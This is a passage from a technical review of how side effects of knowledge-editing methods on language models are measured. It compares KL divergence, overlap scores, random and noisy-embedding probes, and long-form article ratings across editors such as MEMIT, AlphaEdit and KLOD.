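On ZsRE, WISE has three times MEMIT's KL but a higher top-1 overlap, probably because it uses the original weights whenever it classifies a question as unrelated to the facts in its separate memory. Its overlap is nearly the same for the top 1, top 5 and top 10 tokens (53.1%, 57.8% and 57.5%), as one would expect if about half the questions bypassed the memory and kept their original output distributions, while the distributions for the other half changed drastically. Hardly any questions would then have a KL near the average of 1.75.

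#### Agreement between the datasets

If some editors are inherently more local than others, their ranking should be similar on MCF and ZsRE. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ as well:

| Ranking by | Llama 3 | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Exact match on locality prompts | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Two-answer score (MCF) against token accuracy (ZsRE) | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
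| KL | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The comparison slightly favours the new measures. The published values for Llama 3 match a calculation that includes the unedited model as an eleventh entry, which ranks first under KL and overlap by definition. Leaving it out lowers KL's agreement from 0.75 to about 0.70 and raises the third row from −0.09 to about 0.07. The third row also compares two different scores, so some disagreement is expected. Exact match, the only older score available on both datasets, still shows far lower agreement than KL on all three models.

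Stable rankings are only modest evidence of a good measure. An editor might really do more damage in one setting than the other, as WISE seems to, and a good measure should then rank it differently in each. A measure could also produce stable rankings because it consistently detects something other than lost knowledge.

### What the reference signal can establish

The perfect correlations in the preservation experiment do not prove that KL measures locality. The reference signal is the size of the change inside the edited layers, and KL is the size of the change in the output. A larger change in the layers usually produces a larger change in the output, so almost any measure of total change would have matched the ranking. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine locality.

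Their results for Qwen2.5 illustrate how loosely the change at the reference keys can be connected to KL. At the heaviest preservation weight, the average change at those keys was similar after the MCF and ZsRE edits (0.19 and 0.25), but KL was 0.03 for MCF and 0.92 for ZsRE. Among the more heavily edited ZsRE models, lowering λ from 1,500 to 150 increased the change at the reference keys sixfold in layer 4 but reduced it by more than a third in layer 8.

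The experiment can't show whether the changes KL detects matter, but this is not an objection to KL as a measure of change.

### One token is not an answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues compute both measures at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. They do this to avoid teacher forcing, which gives the model credit for finishing a phrase it has been partly given. They concede that this approach misses longer-range effects.

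The omission matters most for models that reply in sentences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct might answer the question about Desmond Doss's father with "The role was played by Hugo Weaving". An edit could replace Weaving with another actor and leave the probability of "The" unchanged. KL would be zero and top-1 overlap would be 100%, even though the answer is now wrong.

*KLOD* extends the measurement to every token of the dataset's answer. This covers more of the text but brings back teacher forcing, and the model might never have written that answer. A third option avoids both problems. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole replies is equal to a sum over positions:

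KL(whole replies) = average over replies y from the unedited model of Σₜ KL(next token after q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A researcher could let the unedited model write several replies to each question, feed those replies to both the unedited and edited models, and add up the divergence at each token. In the Weaving example, the divergence would jump at the actor's name. This takes more computation but still needs no reference answers or judge.

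### Lost knowledge or a new answer format?

Some of the largest shifts on ZsRE may have little to do with knowledge. If learning 2,000 bare answers such as "1958" also teaches a model to answer briefly, a reply that used to begin with "The" may now begin with "Hugo". The top token changes and the KL divergence is high, even though both replies name the same actor.

Several results in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* suggest that edits may raise exact match by teaching the model to give shorter answers, though this is an inference that no experiment in the paper tests directly. Llama 3's exact match rose from 0.2% to 10.0% with AdaEdit, 9.9% with PMET and 5.1% with MEMIT. Edits to unrelated facts can't have taught the model who played Desmond Doss's father, but they could have taught it to leave out the rest of the sentence. PMET and AdaEdit, which raise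 exact match the most, also have the lowest overlap apart from RLEdit.

The pattern across different values of k fits too. These are the overlaps for Llama 3:

| Editor | MCF: top-1 | MCF: top-10 | ZsRE: top-1 | ZsRE: top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.8% | 73.8% | 46.0% | 71.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.2% | 67.9% | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| PMET | 61.2% | 58.8% | 13.1% | 42.2% |

On MCF, where the prompts are unfinished sentences and there is no reply format to learn, the top-1 and top-10 overlaps are close. On ZsRE, the top-10 overlap is far higher. The edited model's top prediction often changes while its top ten candidates stay much the same, as would happen if "The" had dropped a few places and the bare answer had moved up. Qwen2.5, which is also trained to follow instructions, shows the same gap with MEMIT (15.0% top-1 overlap and 31.1% top-10 overlap). GPT-2 XL, which has no such training,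 shows the reverse (70.6% top-1 and 49.5% top-10), and its exact match stays below 1%.

A change of format probably doesn't explain all of the difference in outputs. With PMET, 87% of first tokens changed, but exact match reached only 9.9%. In the audit, Llama 3's answers matched the dataset's on about a third of ZsRE questions, so a model that had switched completely to bare answers and lost no knowledge could have scored up to about 33%. The gap of about 23 points could reflect correct answers worded differently or real losses of knowledge.

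We could test this by instructing both models to reply with only the answer, then measuring the overlap again. If the overlap recovered, the edits had mainly changed the format. A user may still object to a model that suddenly answers every question in two words. This is also a side effect that KL should detect, but it is much less serious than forgetting the facts.

### How much change is harmful

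The format problem is one case of a more general limitation, which is that the KL formula doesn't account for what tokens mean. If "MIT" and "Google" start out equally likely as answers to a question about someone's employer, an edit that moves 40% of the probability from "Massachusetts" to "MIT" raises KL exactly as much as one that moves it to "Google".

*KLOD* reports both KL and general ability, which shows how much the two can differ. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits. "Matching predictions" is the share of tokens in locality answers for which the edited and unedited models have the same top choice. "General ability" is the average score on five benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation. UltraEdit computes its weight changes without training, and LocFT-BF fine-tunes the model on all the edits in shuffled batches.

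| Editor | KL on edit prompts, new object excluded | KL on locality answers | Matching predictions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0 | 100% | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 5.60 | 4.81 | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 4.65 | 4.52 | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 8.97 | 10.14 | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 0.15 | 1.13 | 44.8% | 60.8 |

AlphaEdit and UltraEdit have nearly the same KL on locality answers, but UltraEdit's model performs almost as well on the benchmarks as before, while AlphaEdit's has lost more than half its score. LocFT-BF has twice AlphaEdit's KL but does much better on the benchmarks. These results are compatible because the KL figures come from CounterFact prompts and the benchmarks use quite different text. Still, the KL figures could not have been used to predict which of these models was still usable.

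The table also shows how much KL depends on the set-up. AlphaEdit has a KL of 4.81 here, but 0.63 in Liu, Xu and colleagues' comparison, which used the same model and edits from the same source. The tests in this table used more edits, applied them in batches of 100 instead of all at once, and averaged KL over every token of the answer. A threshold such as "below 0.5 nats is safe" would be meaningless without these details.

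### Editors that train on KL

KLOD is the only editor in the table that uses KL as its main protection during training. Using KL in an editor isn't new in itself, since ROME already includes a KL term that keeps the continuation of one short prompt about the subject close to the original. KLOD applies the idea at every token of the edited statement. Its objective has three parts:

L = L_odds + 0.6 × L_nt + 1.2 × L_prefix

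L_odds raises the probability of the new object only until it reaches 85%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing it towards 100%. L_prefix is the KL divergence at the tokens before the answer, where nothing should change. L_nt is the KL divergence at the answer itself, after removing the new object from both distributions and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

L_nt excludes the new object because a successful edit has to change its probability. Suppose the edit prompt for the Louvre starts from the four-word distribution, with "Rome" at 0.10, and the edit raises it to 0.85 while the other three words shrink in proportion. The full KL is 1.40 nats, although nothing has gone wrong. Without "Rome", the two distributions are identical and L_nt is zero.

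The KL terms account for most of the matching predictions. On CounterFact, removing L_nt lowered the share of matching predictions from 44.8% to 9.2%, and removing both KL terms lowered it to 2.0%, so the cap on the new object's probability achieves very little alone. Without L_prefix, the share was 41.3% with L_nt and 32.9% when the full KL replaced L_nt.

Some of KLOD's locality comes at the expense of the edit. With the cap at 85%, its edits carried over to 47.4% of paraphrases, compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF. With the cap at nearly 100%, they carried over to 62.4%, but the share of matching predictions fell to 19.5%. That is still ten times LocFT-BF's share, and the edits generalised better than LocFT-BF's, so weaker edits can't be the main reason for KLOD's better locality.

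An editor trained to keep KL low will score well on KL, so the measure is less useful as a test, especially on the prompts used in training. KLOD trains only on the edit prompts, where its KL with the new object excluded is 61 times lower than LocFT-BF's. On locality answers, which were not used in training, its KL is 9 times lower. Only the second figure is evidence of locality, and it is still a large improvement. The benchmark scores and the matching predictions also improved, although KLOD optimises neither directly.

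*KLOD* also reports percentiles for KL on the edit prompts and their paraphrases, with the new object excluded. The median is 0.17 nats, and even the 99th percentile, 3.12, is well below LocFT-BF's median of 8.37, so the low average does not conceal a few extreme shifts. Yet the editor with the lowest KL in the comparison still changed more than half of the model's predictions on CounterFact locality prompts.

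A later editor could train on neighbourhood prompts, and a low KL on CounterFact would then be weak evidence that the rest of the model was unchanged. A fair test of such an editor needs prompts unlike anything in its training. These are easy to find because KL doesn't need correct answers, so any text can serve as a prompt.

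## Probing far from the edited fact

Testing an edited model on random prompts avoids the need to guess where the edit has done harm. But most of these prompts are unrelated to the edit, so the sample may miss damage that affects only a few prompts.

### How many prompts are enough

If an edit harms 5% of unrelated prompts, ten random prompts will all miss the damage about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). ZsRE pairs each edit with a single unrelated question, which would miss it 95% of the time. A tester would need 59 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

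A clean result is limited in the same way. If an edit harms a share p of all prompts, then n random prompts show no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate of harm that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an edit causes no failures on n randomly sampled prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 100 prompts without a failure, the edit could still be harming up to 3% of prompts. Lowering the limit to one prompt in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. For ten prompts the approximation is a little rough, giving 30% when the exact limit is 26%.

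These limits apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If all ten Darrieux prompts give the same result before and after the edit, the edit probably harms no more than about a quarter of all prompts about French speakers' native language, but it could harm any share of other prompts.

Averages over thousands of edits have a different weakness, which is that they can be precise but cover only neighbours. Testing 2,000 edits with ten prompts each gives 20,000 results. If 5% of them are failures, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points when the results are independent, and about half a point when all ten prompts for an edit pass or fail together. Another 20,000 neighbourhood prompts would still not test facts far from the edit.

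An average can also hide how the damage is distributed. A 5% failure rate could mean that every edit harms one prompt in twenty, or that one edit in twenty harms every prompt. With ten prompts per edit, about 60% of edits would have no failures in the first case and 95% in the second, so reporting the number of edits with no failures would distinguish the two.

### Random probes in the first editors

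Model-editing researchers used random probes before they used neighbourhood prompts. In *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues edited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each of their 1,000 edits gave one test image a random label. After each edit, they measured the "drawdown", the absolute change in the classifier's error rate on all 10,000 test images.

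The unedited classifier had an error rate of 6.3%, and editing it by ordinary gradient descent raised that rate by an average of 3.8 points. A better optimiser reduced the increase to 1.77 points. Training the network in advance to be easy to edit, with a KL penalty for changed predictions on random images, reduced it to 0.86 points.

The test set was large enough for Sinitsin and colleagues to see which images the damage affected. Without the special training, most of them were from the class that the edited image had originally belonged to. So a test that didn't favour nearby inputs still found most of the harm close to the edit, which supports the reasoning behind neighbourhood prompts.

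De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, applied a similar idea to facts. Their editor, KnowledgeEditor, is a second network that predicts the weight changes for an edit. During its training, they limited the KL divergence between the original and edited models on a sample of other inputs. They then tested it on validation data in two ways. Retain accuracy is the share of other inputs for which the edited model still gives the original model's answer. Performance deterioration is the relative loss of accuracy against the dataset's answers. These are their results for a question-answering model edited with ZsRE questions:

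| Editor | Original answers kept | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 67.6% | 4.5% |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on the size of weight changes instead of KL | 46.7% | 9.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.7% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning changed almost a third of the answers but lowered accuracy by only 4.5%, or about one percentage point, since the unedited model answered 22.1% of the questions correctly. Most of the changed answers were presumably wrong both before and after the edit. De Cao and colleagues argue that keeping even these answers unchanged matters in production, where a company may have tested and analysed the model's predictions at length.

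Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, found a similar pattern by changing a model's beliefs one at a time and checking which of its other beliefs changed. Beliefs that were already incorrect were the most likely to change, and a few highly connected beliefs influenced a large fraction of the others.

The other common score from this period was MEND's version of drawdown. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, measured either a loss of accuracy or a rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model finds real text less probable. They drew the test inputs at random from data similar to the model's training data:

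- questions from ZsRE or Natural Questions for question-answering models
- claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, for a classifier
- passages from Wikipedia or the web for models that write text

On T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy was below 0.001 for all four editors tested, including plain fine-tuning. This measure did not distinguish MEND, which had an edit success of 89%, from KnowledgeEditor, which had only 4% at this scale. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the edits may have acted as extra training in question answering, which offset some of the harm. Perplexity on web text was more sensitive. On GPT-J, it rose by 0.125 after fine-tuning and by 0.031 after MEND.

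In one of Mitchell and colleagues' own examples, MEND corrected a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but the model then also named him as the vice president. A random sample of questions is very unlikely to include the vice-president question. Even if it did, the loss of accuracy would be zero, because the model's earlier answer was also wrong. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that their locality examples were "not challenging enough" and suggested looking for harder ones. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, published the following year, are harder, and MEND did badly on them.

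Hase and colleagues had already proposed both kinds of prompt. For an edit to "A viper is a vertebrate", a random probe might be "Chile is a country". A "local neutral" probe is similar to the edit but logically independent of it, such as the claim that a viper is venomous. They reported the share of unchanged predictions separately for each kind and added a KL penalty for each to the editor's training. Later work has continued to train editors to limit changes on unrelated inputs. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), for example, describes an editor that replaces a model's internal representation of an entity and uses a KL penalty to keep its outputs on such inputs close to the original.

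### Random text alongside targeted controls

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of targeted and random probes. Its edits remove memorised text, not facts. Given the beginning of a passage, the unedited model reproduces the next 20 tokens almost exactly, and the edit is meant to stop this. The paper's method, OVE-MA, makes chosen tokens in the passage less likely by changing what a few MLP neurons add to the model's internal state. The paper compares OVE-MA with REVS, an earlier method that makes hundreds of smaller changes per passage.

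They look for side effects at three distances from the edit. The first test uses same-target controls, which are other sentences whose correct next token is one that the compared methods tried to suppress. The unedited model gets all of these right, so any error after an edit is damage. They also measure KL divergence on 20 random contexts per edit, and the change in average loss per token on passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They restore the original weights before each new edit.

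| Model and method | Errors on same-target controls | KL on random contexts (nats) | Rise in WikiText loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.0051 |
| OLMo-7B, REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Llama-2-7B, OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 4.3% | 0.0024 | 0.0000 |
| Llama-2-7B, OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 16.0% | 0.0148 | 0.0007 |
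| Llama-2-7B, REVS | 12.4% | 1.0619 | 0.8737 |

On OLMo-7B, five OVE-MA updates made the model fail nearly one in five of the same-target controls, but the random contexts hardly changed. With 20 updates, the model failed more than half of the controls, and KL on random contexts was still only 0.0023. This is expected, because a small random sample will usually miss the affected contexts. If one context in a thousand calls for a suppressed token, a sample of 20 will include no such context 98% of the time.

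The comparison with REVS on these controls may be slightly unfair to OVE-MA. REVS targets one token per passage, while OVE-MA can target several. The controls cover the tokens that any of the compared methods targeted, so some of OVE-MA's extra errors may come from tokens that REVS never tried to suppress.

On Llama-2-7B, REVS made slightly fewer errors than the 20-update version of OVE-MA on the same-target controls, but its KL on random contexts was about 70 times higher. The edited model's scores on three general benchmarks also fell by 4 to 9 points, so the damage was widespread. This may be partly because the researchers used REVS settings from another model, including some limits larger than Llama-2's entire vocabulary. After they adapted the settings, the KL was still 0.69.

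Random and targeted probes therefore cannot replace each other. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand belongs to a particular group and that an edit harms half of this group. The overall rate of harm is 0.05%, and a researcher would need about 6,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding a single case. Five prompts from the group would find one 97% of the time, but only if someone had thought to test that group. Reports should also give the two results separately, because the random prompts would hide the targeted failures in a pooled average.

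A mean KL over random contexts can hide rare failures in the same way. The mean of 0.0004 on OLMo-7B could come from a KL of 0.4 nats in one context out of a thousand and no change in the rest. This is a reason to also report high percentiles, as *KLOD* does.

WikiText loss was better at detecting a general collapse. Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B in sequence, without restoring the weights between edits. With five updates per edit, OVE-MA had raised WikiText perplexity by 1.3 after 50 edits, from a starting value of 16.6. After 100 edits the average rise was 53, but individual runs ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. General benchmarks are similarly coarse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that most editors left Llama-2-7B's benchmark scores largely intact when they made fewer than about 20 edits.

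### Adding noise to the prompt's embeddings

A dataset contains only the prompts that someone thought to write. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to get around this by testing edited models on inputs that don't correspond to any text. A language model begins by converting each token into a vector called its embedding, and their benchmark, EVK-Bench, changes these vectors directly. The test has four steps:

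1. Take a prompt from CounterFact and look up the embedding of each token.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every coordinate.
3. Run the original and edited models on the same noisy embeddings.
4. Take each model's final hidden state at the last token, the vector from which it predicts the next token, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two.

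Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An editor's embedding stability is the average cosine similarity over 6,000 noisy prompts, multiplied by 100. Text stability is calculated the same way from 5,000 CounterFact prompts without noise. The unedited model scores 100 on both by definition.

The table gives results after 1,000 edits. Each cell shows the neighbourhood score on CounterFact, then embedding stability, then text stability. The last row shows AlphaEdit with EVK-Align, a training penalty from the same paper.

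| Editor | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.7 / 100 / 100 | 90.0 / 100 / 100 | 83.9 / 100 / 100 |
| ROME | 52.4 / 54.1 / 56.9 | 45.2 / 52.1 / 50.6 | 50.6 / 55.5 / 57.3 |
| PRUNE | 53.7 / 59.7 / 61.3 | 56.2 / 74.1 / 64.6 | 57.9 / 71.9 / 62.2 |
| MEMIT | 67.6 / 65.3 / 67.9 | 70.1 / 83.7 / 71.4 | 70.8 / 83.7 / 75.7 |
| RECT | 67.6 / 67.6 / 69.5 | 70.7 / 83.8 / 72.4 | 72.8 / 84.1 / 77.2 |
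| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 67.7 / 75.6 | 77.2 / 83.3 / 74.0 | 78.6 / 87.1 / 83.4 |
| AlphaEdit with EVK-Align | 72.3 / 69.5 / 76.6 | 80.0 / 84.4 / 74.7 | 80.5 / 88.2 / 83.8 |

On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit has a neighbourhood score of 70.1, fairly close to the unedited model's 78.7, and an embedding stability of 67.7. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the neighbourhood score is a percentage of prompts, while embedding stability is an average cosine and not a percentage of what the model has kept. These numbers alone therefore don't show that conventional benchmarks overestimate how well editors work, although Liu, Chen and colleagues interpret results like this as a sign that they do.

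The rankings are easier to compare, and they hardly differ. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, embedding stability puts all six edited models in the same order as the neighbourhood score. The one difference is on Llama 3, where AlphaEdit is 6.5 points ahead of RECT on neighbourhood prompts but half a point behind on embedding stability. Text stability gives the same order as the neighbourhood score on all three models. EVK-Bench therefore adds little to the standard test for someone choosing among these editors. CounterFact+, by contrast, moved FT-L from last place to first on GPT-2 XL. The rankings may agree partly because of the 1,000 edits, since damage on that scale probably shows up on most prompts.

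### What the noisy prompts measure

The noisy prompts are versions of CounterFact's own prompts, so some of the change may be intended. Suppose the noise affects only the relation in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The embeddings for her name are intact, and an editor like ROME acts mainly at the name, so the edited model's hidden state should move towards "English", as intended. EVK-Bench counts this movement as damage. Separate scores for subject noise and relation noise would help distinguish intended changes from damage, but the published figures combine all three kinds of noise. The benchmark also uses 2,000 prompts for 1,000 edits, so some prompts probably concern facts that no edit changed.

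More noise creates the opposite problem. A standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate adds up to a noise vector about 12 units long for each token in GPT-2 XL, whose embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, and about 19 units long in Llama 3 and GPT-J, whose embeddings have 4,096. If a token's own embedding is much shorter than that, little of the original word survives, and the test measures how the models respond to an input that no user could type. Liu, Chen and colleagues show in a two-dimensional projection that the noisy prompts occupy different regions from the neighbourhood prompts. This supports their claim of wider coverage but doesn't show that real questions ever lead a model into those regions.

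Cosine similarity can also stay close to 1 when an edit changes the model's answer. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a model scores each possible next word by multiplying the hidden state with that word's output vector. Suppose the hidden state is 100 units long, the output vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are one unit apart, and "Paris" scores 2 higher, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as "Rome". An edit that moves the hidden state four units in the direction from the "Paris" vector to the "Rome" vector makes "Rome" 7.4 times as likely as "Paris". The cosine similarity between the two states is 0.9992, so embedding stability would be 99.92.

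The score can also fall without affecting the answer. If the edit instead adds 100 units in a direction perpendicular to both output vectors, "Paris" keeps the same lead over "Rome" but the cosine drops to 0.71.

It is also unclear what counts as a bad score. After 1,000 ROME edits, all three models wrote text with almost no resemblance to the reference articles, but their embedding stability was still between 52 and 56. If a ruined model scores above 50, only about the top half of the scale may be useful. AlphaEdit's 67.7 on GPT-2 XL is closer to ROME's 54.1 than to the score of an unedited model, yet AlphaEdit's model did better than the unedited one on resemblance to the reference articles. The cosine between the unedited model's hidden states on two unrelated prompts would give a natural floor for the scale.

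### Using the noisy prompts in training

EVK-Align uses the same kind of noisy prompt to limit side effects while an edit takes place. It adds a second term to L_edit, the loss that editors like ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit minimise in their search for a new value:

L = L_edit + λ · KL(original model ‖ edited model), measured on noisy versions of the edit prompt

To save computation, the KL term covers only the original model's 10 most likely next tokens early in the search and the 50 most likely later.

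Adding the penalty to AlphaEdit raised the neighbourhood score by 1.9 to 2.8 points, embedding stability by 1.0 to 1.8 and text stability by 0.4 to 1.0. As with KLOD, the better evidence of locality is the gain on prompts outside the training, which here are the neighbourhood prompts. Success on paraphrases fell slightly, by 1.1 to 1.5 points on the three models.

Some noisy prompts may still be close to the edit prompt, and tests with different amounts of noise are consistent with this concern. On Llama 3, reducing the standard deviation of the noise in training from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the neighbourhood score from 77.7 to 80.3 but lowered edit success from 99.1% to 98.6% and paraphrase success from 90.9% to 90.2%. With less noise, the penalty holds the model to its old output on inputs that closely resemble the edit prompt, where the output should change. The losses are too small to prove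 that this caused them, since the drop in edit success is only five edits out of 1,000. Using ten noisy prompts per edit instead of one more than tripled the running time and didn't improve the neighbourhood score.

EVK-Bench could improve its scoring by replacing cosine similarity with the KL divergence that EVK-Align already uses as a penalty, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities on noisy prompts. The score would then fall when probability shifts from "Paris" to "Rome", but not when the hidden state changes without affecting the probabilities.

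## Reading what the edited model writes

A change too small to notice in the first token of an answer can still add up over a long text. Suppose an edit adds a 0.25% chance, at every token, that the model turns to a topic unrelated to the prompt. A one-token test would show a shift of 0.25 percentage points, which most researchers would ignore. After 100 tokens, the chance that the text has gone off topic is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 22%. After 300 tokens, it is 53%.

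To catch the side effects that neighbourhood tests miss, researchers can have the edited model write text and have a person or another model judge it, but different judges disagree about the same text.

### Short answers in the model's own words

The smallest change from token scores is to ask the usual locality questions and let the model answer freely. Yang and colleagues, whose results after 1,000 edits showed how much teacher forcing can inflate an editor's scores, also compared the two methods after single edits. The table gives locality on Llama-3-8B in percent, first with teacher forcing and then with free answers judged by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. QAEdit, their own benchmark, takes its edits from three collections of trivia and search questions.

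| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4 → 92.3 | 93.1 → 84.5 | 98.2 → 92.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.8 → 88.9 | 91.8 → 82.8 | 96.7 → 88.1 |
| WISE | 99.3 → 87.3 | 84.7 → 93.1 | 99.4 → 88.1 |
| FT-M | 95.3 → 59.7 | 24.3 → 13.8 | 91.7 → 61.0 |

GRACE, an editor that stores its edits outside the model's weights, scored 100% in every column. No model answers every ZsRE question correctly, so these figures evidently measure agreement with the unedited model.

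Yang and colleagues conclude that a single edit generally has little effect on the rest of the model. That is fair for ROME and MEMIT, but the measured loss depends on the procedure. On ZsRE, the loss after one ROME edit is less than 1% of answers under one procedure and about 8% under the other. For FT-M, the corresponding losses are about 5% and 40%.

Part of the difference probably comes from what a model writes after the point where token scoring stops. One edited model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". When models answered the edited questions without a preceding instruction and wrote until they stopped on their own, FT-M's success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

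After 1,000 successive edits, ROME keeps less than 10% of the answers under either procedure, so the choice hardly matters. WISE kept between 97% and 100% of the free answers on all three models tested after 1,000 ZsRE edits, but only 18.4%, 0.3% and 10.4% after 1,000 QAEdit edits. The locality questions came from Natural Questions in both cases, and only the edits differed. Natural Questions is also one of the sources of QAEdit's edits, so the classifier that decides when WISE uses its original weights had probably been separating edits from unrelated questions by their style. A locality test is easy for such an editor when the test questions look nothing like the edits.

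Free-form answers also need a scoring rule, and the simplest is to search the text for the expected string. According to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), this rule produces more false positives once the text exceeds about 30 tokens, presumably because a longer text is more likely to contain the string by accident. Scoring longer answers therefore requires reading them.

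### Two linked articles

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, asked edited models to write two articles for each edit. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the first prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers listed properties, such as the country and the architect. The second asks for an article about a closely linked entity, here the Champ de Mars, the park next to the tower. A WikiData query picks the entity that shares the most properties with the edited subject. The prompts name the properties without giving their values, so the model has to supply the facts.

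A reader then rates nine statements about each pair of articles from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two of them measure locality, under the name "factual consistency". For these, the reader judges whether, apart from the new fact, most of the old facts are still true in each article. The others cover whether the edit shows, whether the articles contradict themselves or each other, and whether they stay on topic and read naturally.

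Students rated a small sample. For the main experiment, the team trained a separate copy of DeBERTa, a small language model, for each of the nine statements, using mostly GPT-4's ratings as training data. They also trained a classifier to decide whether an article supports a given true statement, contradicts it or does neither. The share of contradicted statements gives a second measure of drift that doesn't depend on how raters interpret a seven-point scale.

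The main experiment covered 300 edits for each editor, 100 from CounterFact and 200 from ZsRE. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME lowered the average factual consistency of the subject articles from 3.5 to 1.9, and MEMIT lowered it to 2.0. According to the classifier, articles written after ROME and MEMIT edits also contradicted more true statements than the unedited model's articles did.

These are the CounterFact results on that model, next to locality scores that the team calculated in the usual way from the next few tokens:

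| Editor | Token-based locality | New fact shows in subject article | Old facts hold, subject article | Old facts hold, linked article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| IKE | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| MEMIT | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| FT with a limit on weight changes | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| ROME | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

MEMIT and ROME have the two best token-based scores but lose more than half of the original rating for old facts in the subject articles. IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, has the worst token-based score and loses almost nothing. On this model, fine-tuning is just as bad as ROME and MEMIT, the two methods Rosati and colleagues single out for drift, but it does better on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

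The third column shows why the table should not be read as a ranking. MEND and IKE preserve the old facts here partly because their edits barely show up in the articles. The same trade-off made FT-L look safe on CounterFact+.

Across individual edits, the correlation between factual consistency and the token-based scores lay between −0.08 and 0.05. The long articles do measure something new, as Rosati and colleagues infer from this, but the correlation would also be pushed towards zero by noise in the ratings and by the lack of variation in token-based locality, which was 94% or more. The averages in the table are better evidence than the correlation that the tests disagree.

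### What goes wrong in the articles

One MEMIT edit to GPT-J moved the birthplace of the French actress Jeanne Moreau to Poland. In the edited model's article about her, she was born in Warsaw in 1948, so the year was also wrong, by two decades. In the linked article about her teacher, Denis d'Inès, he was born in Krakow, the son of a Polish sculptor, although a pupil's birthplace implies nothing about her teacher's. A neighbourhood prompt about d'Inès could have caught the wrong birthplace, but only if somebody had chosen him, and it would have compared only two countries.

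Poland's appearance is suspicious, but showing that the edit put it there would take several samples from both the edited and unedited models. Rosati and colleagues sampled the text with a good deal of randomness and don't print the unedited model's article about d'Inès. Unedited GPT-J also scored only 2.3 for factual consistency, so it already invents much of what it writes about minor figures.

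Another failure is visible only to someone who reads both articles. A MEMIT edit to Llama-2-7b-chat moved the birthplace of the writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The subject article then described him as a Russian-born cosplayer, born in 1985, while the linked article, about the French author Benoîte Groult, still mentioned him as her friend and fellow writer. The edit had in effect created a second man with the same name. It would count as a success when scored on the edit prompt, and a score for Groult would show no error.

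### How good are the raters?

The human survey used only 12 edits, with articles from the unedited model, the ROME-edited model and human writers. The raters were computer science graduate students, who each spent about an hour on the survey. Their overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.348, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.3 after the first round, and the team then replaced the weakest responses with those of four new volunteers.

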